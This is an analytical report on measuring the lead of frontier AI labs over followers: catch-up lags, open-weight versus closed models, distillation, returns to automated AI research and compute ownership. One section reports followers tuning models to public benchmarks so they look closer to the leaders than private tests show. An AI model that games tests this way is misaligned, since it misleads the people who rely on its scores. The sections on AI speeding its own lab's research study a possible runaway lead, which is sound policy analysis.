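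In this example the gap g in task length stays at 2.3, because g depends on the ratio. Fogelson and colleagues would still say task length doesn't converge, because the difference in steps grows. So their finding on whether a score converges doesn't determine whether a gap is in the runaway regime. In their model, the leader's compute grows faster by assumption, not because the leader is ahead. In the one-equation law, that is an outside advantage, with λ at zero.

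The right measure depends on what people do with the capability. For some uses, it is enough to measure whether a model passes a threshold. Any cheap smartphone can now beat the world chess champion, so a stronger chess program doesn't help someone who only wants to beat a human. The same may be true of some dangerous capabilities, such as reproducing a known software vulnerability, because most of the harm becomes possible once a model can do it reliably. For other uses, even a tiny lead matters, as when a contract always goes to the best model. An unbounded measure is safer for monitoring λx, because a bounded one will show gaps closing near its limit whether or not followers are copying anything. A bounded measure can also mislead early on, since the gap in scores usually widens before it shrinks.

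### How to measure a catch-up lag

A lag in months avoids part of this problem. Turning accuracy into task length doesn't change which model is better, so it doesn't change the dates on which leader and follower pass a given level either. The measurement takes four steps:

1. Choose a test whose tasks and scoring have stayed the same, and fix a score on it.
2. Find the first leading model to reach that score and the first follower to reach it, and count the months between their releases.
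3. Repeat this for many scores, spread over the whole range.
4. Keep the scores that no follower has reached, and record each as a lag of at least the time since the leader reached it.

The lag needs to be measured repeatedly because leaders improve in jumps. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number, Epoch AI scores Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in April 2026, at 151.6. GPT-5 had reached 150.0 in August 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro had reached 153.5 that November. Kimi K2.6 therefore beat a model from eight months earlier but fell short of one from five months earlier, so a single measurement could put the lag at either five or eight months.

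The score levels that followers have not yet matched are most informative after the leader makes a big jump. Suppose followers took 3, 4 and 5 months to match three levels, and have still not matched two others that the leader reached 6 and 7 months ago. The three completed lags average 4 months, but across all five levels the median is 5 months and the average is at least 5. Someone who leaves out the unmatched levels will report a stable lag just when followers are starting to fall behind. If the leader reached some levels only recently, they can be included using a survival estimate such as Kaplan–Meier, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study.

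The lag also depends on the day it is measured. Between two follower releases, it grows by one day every day. If a new follower comes out every four months and is two months behind on its release day, the lag runs from two months to six and averages four. A list of release-day lags includes only the low points.

No single benchmark works for all years, because old tests become too easy and new ones start too hard. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, therefore uses a different set of tests for each era and sets the best result in each to 100. This is a reasonable way to find who had caught up at the time, but it doesn't allow the size of gaps to be compared across eras, because 10 points in one era need not equal 10 points in another.

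### From months back to a gap

The size of the gap is the lag multiplied by the leader's pace, so a lag in months alone doesn't determine it. Epoch AI reports that open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of about four months and 8 index points from January to May 2026, which implies that the leaders gain about 24 points a year. If the leaders doubled their pace and followers stayed four months behind, the gap would be 16 points. Index points already behave roughly like logarithms of compute, so the difference in points serves as g here.

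The figure of 24 points a year is too high, though. The leading score rose from 150.0 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 159.4 with GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, or about 13 points a year. The discrepancy comes mainly from Epoch's lenient test for whether a follower has caught up. Epoch resamples its benchmark results many times and counts a follower as level with an earlier leader if the follower scores higher in at least 5% of the samples. When Epoch required the follower's estimated score to be strictly higher, the lag rose to six months, which implies 16 points a year. The 8-point gap compares the estimated scores directly, without that leniency, so it is more accurate to use the strict lag when converting a lag into a gap, and better still to measure the pace separately.

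The benefit of the doubt is understandable because the scores are uncertain. Epoch's interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, which includes the estimates for both GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Many of the errors are common to all models, so comparisons between models are more precise than that range suggests, but differences of a point or two mean little.

Scores on the index also change between versions. In October 2025, Epoch AI described a gap of about 7 points as similar to the distance between the OpenAI models o3 and GPT-5. In the scores it published in May 2026, those two models are less than 3 points apart, presumably because new results changed the estimates for older models. So the 7 points of 2025 and the 8 points of 2026 are not comparable. A monitor should recalculate past gaps from the current version of an index rather than copy them from old reports.

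Task length gives a cleaner conversion because ratios of task lengths are meaningful. METR, an organization that tests AI agents, rates a model by how many hours a human would need for the tasks it completes half the time. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fits trends to METR's results and finds that open-weight models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months. Closed models' task length doubles every 5.5 months, so the leader's tasks are 2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) = 1.74 times as long, and g is ln(1.74) = 0.55. If closed models doubled twice as fast and the lag stayed the same, the ratio would be 3.0 and g would be 1.1.

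Mozilla also finds that the task length of open-weight models doubles every 3.9 months, faster than that of closed models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. The gap may really be closing, or the trends may be unreliable because they were fitted to a few models over a short period. If the gap had been closing at this speed, it would have been much larger a year earlier, but other measures of the lag show no such narrowing.

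### The latest lags

On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best public closed model. Raschka (2026) compared the two groups in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, using a version of the Artificial Analysis index that keeps its scale fixed over time. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days before 3 December. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and the other 29 days are the time since then.

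Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* predicted that an open model would reach the frontier on that day. Its opening plot shows open and closed models' scores on the regular Artificial Analysis index, whose tests change between versions. Raschka used the fixed-scale version to avoid this problem.

Followers are further behind in cybersecurity. Barry's October 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, six to seven months behind the best closed models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at about seven months in September 2026 on a different skill, reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

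The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested an earlier model, GLM-5.2, on both short and long hacking tasks, which is close to what the two engineers disagree about. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, reports the results. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier. AISI also ran models on a simulated company network, where an attack requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. There, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model from almost seven months earlier. AISI treats the result on long attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it can't keep a long plan going.

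Each model had the same number of tokens in these comparisons. A full attempt on the network cost about $85 with the closed models and $46 with GLM-5.2. With equal spending, GLM-5.2 could have used more tokens, and its lag might have been shorter. Comparing models at equal spending would be better for an organization with a limited budget.

### Lags between the United States and China

Most published lags are between open-weight and closed models, but news reports often treat them as lags between countries, as Tom's Hardware does with Mozilla's result in *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The two comparisons are similar at present because the best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American. But publishing weights is a business decision, which can change while a country's ability stays the same. Raschka finds that the best American open-weight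 model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier, nearly twice as far as the best Chinese one, even though American companies also make the best closed models.

A measure of the lag between countries should compare each country's best model, whatever its license. Including closed models would have made little difference in the spring of 2026, since the open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored higher on Epoch's index than Qwen 3.6 Max, the most capable model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Which release date to use for the follower depends on what is being measured. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro as a service in October 2026 and published its weights in November. A comparison of countries or firms should use the October date, but the November date is the right one for measuring when anyone can run a capability on their own machines.

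Government evaluators often compare American and Chinese models without estimating the lag between them. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest American models. According to Aspen Digital, a joint test by CAISI and AISI placed Moonshot's Kimi K3 above GLM-5.2 but still significantly below the latest leading models. These findings confirm that a gap existed in the summer of 2026, but they don't show how long a follower needs to reach the leaders' level. A Chinese lag would also partly reflect a shortage of chips, an outside disadvantage.

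### The trend since 2023

Early estimates make the lag look much longer. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites a 2024 Epoch AI report that put it at 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. Epoch's later average for January 2023 to October 2025 was only three months, but most of that apparent improvement must come from the change in method, since the later period includes the earlier one. The 2024 report measured the lag task by task, while the later average used a combined index.

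Series that keep their method show less movement. Epoch's average rose from three months to four in early 2026. Raschka's lags on release days, which use one scale throughout, have no clear direction:

| Open-weight model | Weights published | Days behind on release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Mid-2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 |
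| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 175 |

In cybersecurity, followers caught up somewhat. AISI measured lags of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and 4 to 7 months in July 2026. It reported in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the gap had "broadly held" by the end of the year, with Kimi K3.1 Pro on a par with an Anthropic model from June. These results suggest that the best followers have stayed between two and seven months behind on most public measures, with no strong trend either way. Some of that stability may come from how people measure the gap.

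### Models that leaders keep to themselves

All these lags start from the day the public first sees a leader's model. The leader may have been using it internally for months, and followers also finish their models before they release them. The true lag is therefore

true lag = public lag + leader's holding time − follower's holding time

If the leader and the follower each hold their models back for a month, the two delays cancel out. But suppose the leader starts holding its models back for four months while the follower still waits one. If the public lag stays at four months, the true lag has grown from four months to seven, and no public test will show it. Raschka and Epoch AI both warn that leading labs may have better models than the ones they release.

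Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave it only to selected partners, who used it to find and fix security flaws. Counting only generally available models would leave it out and understate the leaders' abilities. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) dates the model's announcement to about five months before its analysis of GLM-5.3, which can also build complete attacks on its own. The lag between the two models' announcements was therefore at most about five months for this ability, although GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on Barry's wider index.

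For λx, internal models matter more than public ones because a lab can use its best model for research before anyone outside has seen it. The best way to account for this is to ask labs when they first had each model working. Until they provide those dates, a monitor can track whether the time between a model's first mention in a company's own documents and its general release is getting longer.

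### Followers tuned to the tests

Developers can train a model to do well on a known test without improving it much elsewhere. *How far behind are open models?* compares nine public benchmarks with eight whose questions are private. Open-weight models lagged by four to six months on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months on the private ones. Epoch AI reports the same tendency and thinks followers may be optimizing more aggressively for public tests.

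If that difference stayed at about four months, followers would look closer to the leaders than they are, but the trend would be unaffected. If tuning became more common, lags on public tests would shrink even if the real lags didn't. Public and private results should therefore be kept separate, and the difference between their lags is also worth tracking. On the private and public tests together, the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 came out, but Raschka's list puts that model further behind at release than most of the others. With so few models, the choice of benchmarks can reverse the apparent trend.

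### Learning from the leader's answers

One way for followers to catch up is distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. The follower sends the leader's model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. If the answers include the reasoning behind them, the follower can learn the method as well as the result. The follower pays only for the questions and the training, because the leader has already discovered how to produce good answers.

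Like other copying, distillation makes λx more negative. It also tends to leave a lag, because nobody can copy from a model before getting access to it, and collecting its answers and training on them takes time. A follower that relied on distillation alone would stay a few months behind, which is roughly what the data show. But this doesn't prove that distillation is the cause, since published research, staff who change employers and a follower's own discoveries would produce a similar pattern.

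Distillation is distinctive because the leader can restrict it. Linford (2026) reports in *Anthropic's replication tests signal a security threshold* that Anthropic sealed Claude's reasoning in October 2026 to prevent distillation. A leader can also block suspicious accounts or keep its best model private, which increases both its holding time and its followers' difficulties. Suppose AI-assisted research adds 0.2 to λx and copying subtracts 0.5, of which distillation accounts for 0.4. λx is then −0.3, and the lead shrinks. If the leader ended distillation completely, λx would become +0.1 and the lead would grow. A catch-up rate measured while access was open is therefore weak evidence about the rate after access closes.

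Followers may never be able to copy some of what leaders learn. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* predicts that closed labs will gain an advantage by training directly on feedback from their users. A follower can imitate the improved answers but doesn't receive the feedback, so deployment would widen the gap, which is the effect β measures in Sytsma's model.

### What a lag reveals about λx

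A steady lag alone doesn't determine λx, since many combinations of λ and outside advantage can hold a gap steady. When the lag and the pace change slowly,

change in gap ≈ pace × change in lag + lag × change in pace

The lag in months can shrink while the gap in index points widens. If the leaders sped up from gaining 16 index points a year to 32, and the lag fell from six months to four, the gap would still grow from 8 points to almost 11.

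The average lag Epoch measured was three months for 2023 to October 2025 and four months for early 2026, an increase by a factor of 1.33. On the current version of the index, leaders gained about 10 points a year from GPT-4 to GPT-5 and about 13 from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro, an increase by a factor of 1.3. Multiplying the two factors gives a rough estimate that the gap in index points grew by about 75%, even though the lag rose by only one month. The midpoints of the two periods are about 1.8 years apart, so this is a proportional growth rate of about 0.3 a year.

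That figure would be an estimate of λ only if no outside advantage were at work, and it is very imprecise. Rounding the lags to whole months alone allows any value from about 0.15 to 0.5, and GPT-4's score is uncertain by several points. A gap that was levelling off, with negative λ and a constant advantage for the leader, would also have grown. The calculation therefore doesn't support the common view that a steady lag proves followers are keeping up, but it can't establish that the lead is running away either.

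Jumps by the leader are more informative because they change the gap while most other conditions stay the same. Suppose the usual gap is 8 points and a new model raises it to 14. If the excess of 6 points has fallen to 3 after six months, λ is ln(3 ÷ 6) ÷ 0.5, or −1.4 a year. If it is still 6, λ is about zero, and if it has grown to 7, λ is +0.3. The last two cases differ by only one point, so if each measurement of the change has a standard error of 2 points, it takes about 16 jumps to tell them apart with reasonable confidence. At three or four large jumps a year, that is four or five years of data. A strongly negative λ would be apparent much sooner.

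Measurement error also creates false catch-up. Chance has often exaggerated a gap that looks unusually large, so the gap will tend to look smaller at the next measurement even if followers haven't caught up at all. Researchers can avoid this by using one set of benchmarks to pick out the jumps and a separate set to measure the gap before and after them.

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the biggest advances in cybersecurity that AISI had seen since it began testing. When AISI reported that July that open-weight models lagged by 4 to 7 months, those models had matched only leaders from before the jump, and AISI noted that its result didn't predict whether they could match the newer ones. By November, Kimi K3.1 Pro had reached the level of Claude Mythos 5, which came out in June, after the jump. The followers had made an unusually large advance in about the usual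 time, so they must have improved faster than usual.

That is what a negative λx predicts, and it is the best evidence for one in these data. But it is a single case, and AISI used new simulated networks for the later comparison. A method that became known to everyone could also have improved the leaders' models first and the followers' later, regardless of the size of the gap. This also happened while Claude's reasoning was still largely open to followers. The models that followers begin training after October 2026 will provide a better test. If the lag on private benchmarks stays near its old value, followers must be copying by means other than distillation.

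## Test whether AI speeds up its owner's own progress

Copying narrows the technology gap, but two feedback loops could widen it. In one, a lab's AI does the research that produces its next AI. In the other, people's use of a model yields data that improves it, and the better model attracts more use. The research loop is clearly already running. Most of the evidence on it concerns speed, but the sign of λx depends more on how much of the benefit a lab keeps to itself, and there is very little evidence on that.

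### Returns to software research

In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a study for the research organization Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) ask whether AI could keep accelerating its own development on a fixed stock of chips. They count everything except the chips as software: training methods, data, model designs and the tools around a model.

In the simplest example, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and doubling the efficiency of the software takes two papers. After two months, the same chips can run two researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the two researchers need three months to write the next six papers, and four researchers then need four and a half months to write 18. Progress slows down even though the workforce keeps doubling. But if each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers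 as the last, the first three doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and efficiency would in theory become infinite after eight months.

The returns to software research, r, determine which of these happens:

r = doublings of software ÷ doublings of cumulative research input

Cumulative input counts all the research that people or machines have ever done in the field. Each doubling of software takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. Once AI does all the research, the workforce has also doubled, so

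time for the next doubling = 2^(1/r − 1) × time for the last one

At r = 1, every doubling takes the same amount of time. At r = 0.7, each takes 35% longer than the last, and at r = 3, each takes 37% less time. If the first doubling takes a month, a 32-fold improvement takes about ten months at r = 0.7 and less than two and a half at r = 3. An r below 1 therefore doesn't rule out a very fast first year. As long as people still do most of the research, better software adds less to the workforce and the formula doesn't apply.

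To estimate r from past data, researchers divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Eth and Davidson collect these central estimates, all but the last from Epoch AI:

| Field | r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Reinforcement learning (how little data it needs) | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logical satisfiability problems | 3.5 |
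| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Eth and Davidson consider image recognition the most relevant of these to leading AI models, but its estimate has a wide 90% range, from 0.8 to 2.4. The range would be wider if it allowed for the possibility that the number of published authors is a poor measure of research effort. The figure for algorithms in general is even rougher. It divides efficiency gains of 28% a year by growth of about 7% a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees.

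These estimates leave out some improvements, such as better fine-tuning and new abilities that don't show up as efficiency. With those included, Eth and Davidson guess a value between 1 and 4. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2 for a fixed stock of chips, because past researchers had more computing power for experiments every year. That range runs from half of 1 to twice 1, so it leaves open whether automated research would speed up or slow down.

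Some algorithms are useful only at large scale, which is another reason to lower the estimate of r. A new model design might save 10% of the compute in a small training run and 75% in a very large one. Part of the measured progress therefore came from growth in compute and would stop if the stock of chips were fixed. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, concludes that this effect is real but small if companies measure their progress every few months, as he guesses they do. He asks them to publish the data that would settle the question.

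### How much of the speed-up the leader keeps

An r above 1 means that progress accelerates, but two labs can accelerate together. Sytsma's calculation of the upper limit for λx, written as a formula, separates the leader's part:

yearly growth of the gap = 1.4 × (m − 1) × s × θ

Here 1.4 is the current growth rate of software, m is how many times faster research goes once AI does it, s is the share of software progress that matters for the technology gap, and θ is the share of the speed-up that rivals don't get. Sytsma supports his s of 0.5 with estimates that algorithms account for 40% to 60% of AI progress, but he has no such evidence for his θ of 0.25.

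| Share kept by the leader (θ) | Research twice as fast | Four times as fast | Six times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| 25% | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| 50% | 0.35 | 1.05 | 1.75 |
| 100% | 0.70 | 2.10 | 3.50 |

When research is four times as fast, raising θ from 5% to 100% raises the leader's yearly gain from 11% to about eightfold. These figures equal λx only when the gap is 1. The formula also assumes that the follower's research doesn't speed up. If the leader's research becomes four times as fast and the follower's three times as fast, the difference is 1 instead of 3, and the 0.53 in the table becomes 0.18.

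A follower may not even need to develop its own AI that can do AI research. Suppose a leader uses each model to build the next and, after three generations, sells access to the third. A follower can rent that model and use it to build a fourth without having paid for the research behind the earlier ones, and could even end up ahead. On this view, AI that is good at AI research helps anyone who can get access to it, and the leader's past investment gives it no special advantage in building the next model.

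The leader can respond by withholding its best model. It might sell only weaker or narrower models, or limit how much outsiders can use the strongest one. It could also forbid customers from using the model to build competing AI, though it's not obvious how it would enforce that. The leader gives up sales by withholding, while its rivals sell what they have. Withholding also fails if someone steals the model's weights, the trained parameters that let anyone with enough chips run the model.

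Whether withholding is enough depends on r. Suppose two labs have equal chips, AI does all their research, and the follower copies nothing except by using the leader's AI. Let p be the part of the leader's software lead that the follower can't use in its own research. If the follower has only its own model, p is 1, and if it can rent the leader's best model without limits, p is 0. For small gaps,

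λx ≈ software growth rate × (p − 1/r)

Better private AI helps the leader make progress, an effect represented by p. But the leader has already made the easier discoveries, so its next ones are harder than the follower's, an effect represented by 1/r. The lead reinforces itself only if p is greater than 1/r. The table gives λx when software doubles every six months.

| r | Follower uses only its own AI (p = 1) | Follower can use half the lead (p = 0.5) | Follower can use the leader's best model (p = 0) |
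|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | −0.59 | −1.29 | −1.98 |
| 1.4 | +0.40 | −0.30 | −0.99 |
| 2 | +0.69 | 0 | −0.69 |
| 4 | +1.04 | +0.35 | −0.35 |

If r is 1.4, as estimated for image recognition, the leader has to keep more than 71% of its lead out of its rivals' research. At the top of Eth and Davidson's range for fixed chips, the share is still more than half. Any copying of methods raises the required share further. So an r above 1 is necessary for a runaway gap by this route, but far from sufficient if the leader sells its best models.

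Withholding models becomes more effective as progress speeds up. A model three months newer is about 1.4 times as good if software quality doubles every six months, and eight times as good if it doubles every month. A delay that costs a leader little in sales today could therefore deprive followers of much more later.

### How much research AI already does

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three public statistics, including the share of AI research and development that AI performs. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how the company calculated that share. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026, and sorted them into 378 categories. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out each kind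 of task. A separate Claude then graded the AI's part on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy.

By this measure, Claude led about 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means doing most of a task from a high-level request while people only supervise. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, and wasn't fully autonomous in any of it.

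The share of work that AI leads is rising very fast, but it isn't a measure of m. If 26% of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the rest, or smaller, because someone has to check what it does and experiments still wait for chips. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company said in its risk report that August that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. With m below 2 and Sytsma's θ of 0.25, the gap would grow by less than 0.18 a year even if rivals had no AI help.

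Two other measures suggest the same. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a test in which Claude had to choose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. It matched the human researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes trials in which recent models sped up software developers' work, whereas models from early 2025 had slowed experienced developers down. METR now doubts that such trials are reliable.

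None of this is evidence about θ or p. Anthropic's share could rise to 80% while every rival's did the same, and the gap might not change. Anthropic also sells access to Claude, so other labs can use it in their own research, except for whatever Anthropic keeps to itself. The share would be much more useful if several labs measured it the same way and published the results. A monitor could then check whether labs with better internal models automate their research sooner, and whether they then improve faster than the others.

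### The faster fall in pretraining loss

Pretraining loss is a model's loss after the first and longest stage of training. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of it in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's code, which none of them had seen in training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to these figures. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast.

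This might be the result of AI-assisted research, but there is a more ordinary explanation. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, notes that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. The company's president described the model that broke this pattern, around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI may have fixed its problems, applied the accumulated ideas and then used chips it already had for a few larger training runs. gw doesn't insist that this explanation is right, but thinks any other has to be more convincing.

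If the bend came from a backlog, the loss should return to a slower decline in 2027 as the backlog runs out, but if it came from a research loop with r above 1, the decline should keep speeding up. Nine months of data after the bend can't distinguish the two explanations, and a fit with two straight lines isn't designed to, because it assumes a constant pace after the bend.

The measurement may also be unreliable. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that the sample of code is small, and that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into pieces for the model to predict, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The scores may not account for that change. By these scores, OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the models became far more capable.

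Most of that improvement came from reinforcement learning, a later training stage in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for good results. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which have about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. The reverse also seems to happen, since OpenAI's loss bends sharply in early 2026 but Epoch's capability index doesn't. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use additional output, so a model that predicts text better doesn't automatically benefit more from thinking longer. If so, a sevenfold acceleration in loss could mean a much smaller acceleration in what the models can do.

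One company's loss curve is weak evidence of a widening gap. Pachocki acknowledges that publishing it shows competitors more clearly where OpenAI is, but it doesn't tell them how to get there. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December with his company's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, noting that labs rarely share such data. The two companies' scores aren't directly comparable if they use different text and tokenizers, but the timing of bends in their curves is. If one lab's curve steepens and the others' do the same within a year, the gain has spread or had a common cause. If the others don't follow for several years, the first lab has probably kept the gain to itself.

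### Speed-ups that spread

A comparison like this is already possible for capability scores. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits several kinds of curve to four measures of capability and tests how well each curve predicts data not used to fit it. Three of the four measures had accelerated by April 2026, and the cause was reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

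nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of notes that began that year and has continued since, separates Epoch's capability index by lab. OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's didn't. Anthropic's pace roughly doubled in late 2025. The leading score didn't speed up twice, to four times the old pace. Each lab had one doubling, at a different time, and Anthropic then caught up.

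Many people credit AI coding agents for Anthropic's acceleration, but nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic just adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI. Either way, the first lab's faster pace didn't turn into a lasting lead. If two labs each gain 10 points a year and one doubles its pace a year before the other, its lead grows by 10 points and then stops growing. The first lab had a temporary outside advantage, and a λx near or below zero is enough to explain what followed. This is better evidence on how much a leader keeps than anything in the loss data. But it concerns a method that people invented, mostly before AI did much of the research. The delay of about a year was also long compared with the few months by which followers usually trail.

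A monitor needs to measure the difference in research speed between labs with different internal models. Suppose software doubles every six months, so that a three-month lead in internal models is a gap of 0.35. If the lead makes that lab improve 5% faster, the gap grows by 0.07 a year, and the research loop adds 0.07 ÷ 0.35 = 0.2 to λx, which could be enough to change its sign. Anthropic's estimate that its research is faster, but less than twice as fast, is far too coarse to show a 5% difference. Before anyone could estimate this part of λx, labs would have to record how long comparable projects take and when each internal model arrived.

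### Use that improves the model

The second loop has two links: β, the effect of a deployment lead on the technology gap, and ρ, the effect of a technology lead on deployment. Sytsma had no data for either, and the labs' published figures don't identify β because they don't distinguish between what a model learned from its users and what it learned elsewhere.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took one public recipe for building a model and one public collection of training text from each year between 2019 and 2025. They trained small models on combinations of the two and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, while better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. The data improved through wider collection and better filtering of text that anyone could download. The 12-fold gain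 isn't an estimate of β, because no developer's own users supplied the text and a follower could use all of it.

User data may matter more in reinforcement learning, where o3 gained its 22 points over GPT-4o. Records of what users asked for and whether the result satisfied them could supply both tasks and rewards. But labs can also write tasks, buy them or have AI generate them. The value of user data depends on how much it adds to these other sources, which only an experiment can measure.

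A lab could run the experiment by training two copies of a model with the same compute, one with all its user data and one with only as much as a smaller rival would have. Suppose the leader has twice the follower's deployment, a gap of 0.69 in log terms, and a year's worth of the additional data improves the model by the same amount as 10% more compute would, or 0.095 in log terms. If half of software progress counts toward the technology gap, as Sytsma assumes, the gap grows by 0.048 a year, and β is 0.048 ÷ 0.69, or about 0.07.

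Outsiders can't run this experiment, and simply comparing labs would mislead them. Popular models are often better, but people also choose models because they are better, so the correlation mixes β with ρ. To isolate β, an outsider needs something that changes use without changing the model, such as a price cut or a deal that puts the model on millions of phones. If the developer's compute and staff follow their earlier trend, but its later models improve faster than expected in the areas where the new users are active, that is evidence for β. A change in privacy rules that stops a developer from training on some conversations would also help, because it reduces the training data without reducing use.

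Estimating ρ requires a change in the model instead. Suppose two developers sell through the same marketplace at steady prices, and one releases a model that widens its technology lead by 0.2. If its share of their combined use rises from 40% to 44% over the following year, the log ratio of their use rises by 0.16, so ρ is about 0.8. This estimate is probably too high for the wider market, because marketplace customers can switch models by changing a single setting. Companies that have built a model into their software or signed a long contract will respond more slowly.

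The answer also depends on whether the gap is between firms or countries. When an American lab releases a better model and German companies adopt it, the lab's deployment rises relative to its rivals'. Germany's deployment rises too, so the gap between the countries may not change. ρ could therefore be large for firms but close to zero for countries. Data from German users could still improve the American lab's model, but Germany could use the improved model too, unless the lab withheld it.

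Even a small β could matter. With ρ at 0.8, plentiful hardware and the decay rates of 0.15 in Sytsma's "stable gap" example, the loop becomes self-reinforcing once β exceeds 0.028. For a leader with twice the follower's use, the loop reaches this threshold when the additional user data is worth only 4% more compute each year. If copying were as fast as Gan assumes, the threshold would be about 40%. A lab could probably distinguish 4% from 40% with an internal experiment, but whether 10% is above or below the threshold depends on how fast followers copy.

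## Measure who owns and who uses AI computing power

Research, training and everyday use of AI all run on chips, so a lead in computing power could strengthen both the research loop and the user-data loop. Chips are easier to count than research ideas because only a few companies design them and satellites can photograph the buildings that house them. Most of these figures are level indicators, but repeated measurements can show how the hardware gap's growth depends on its size, and prices and waiting times can show whether hardware is the limiting factor.

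### Unit, population and statistic

The usual unit of AI computing power is the H100 equivalent (H100e). In its public database *AI Chip Owners*, Epoch AI calculates a chip's H100e by dividing its peak 8-bit operations per second by an H100's. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 H100e, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million.

Peak speed leaves out memory and the connections between chips, which matter a lot for running AI agents. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li finds that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while its 8-bit computing power grew only 2.6-fold. The choice of unit doesn't affect the gap between two companies with the same mix of chips, but H100e will probably understate the leader's lead if its chips are newer.

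Computing power can be counted by owner, user or country. A chip in Indiana that Amazon owns and Anthropic rents is counted under Amazon by owner, Anthropic by user and the United States by country.

The simplest statistic is the share of computing power held by the five largest owners. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index is the sum of all owners' squared shares, so unlike the top-five share, it depends on how those five divide their holdings. The index is close to 0 if there are many tiny owners and 1 if a single owner has everything. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized owners that would produce the same value.

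### The largest owners

At the end of 2025, the world's AI chips totaled about 20 million H100 equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) lists Google as the largest owner, with about a quarter of the total. The table uses rounded estimates from the same database.

| Owner | Million H100e | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 | 25% | 0.063 |
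| Microsoft | 3.4 | 17% | 0.029 |
| Amazon | 2.5 | 12.5% | 0.016 |
| Meta | 2.3 | 11.5% | 0.013 |
| Oracle | 1.0 | 5% | 0.003 |
| All five | 14.2 | 71% | 0.123 |

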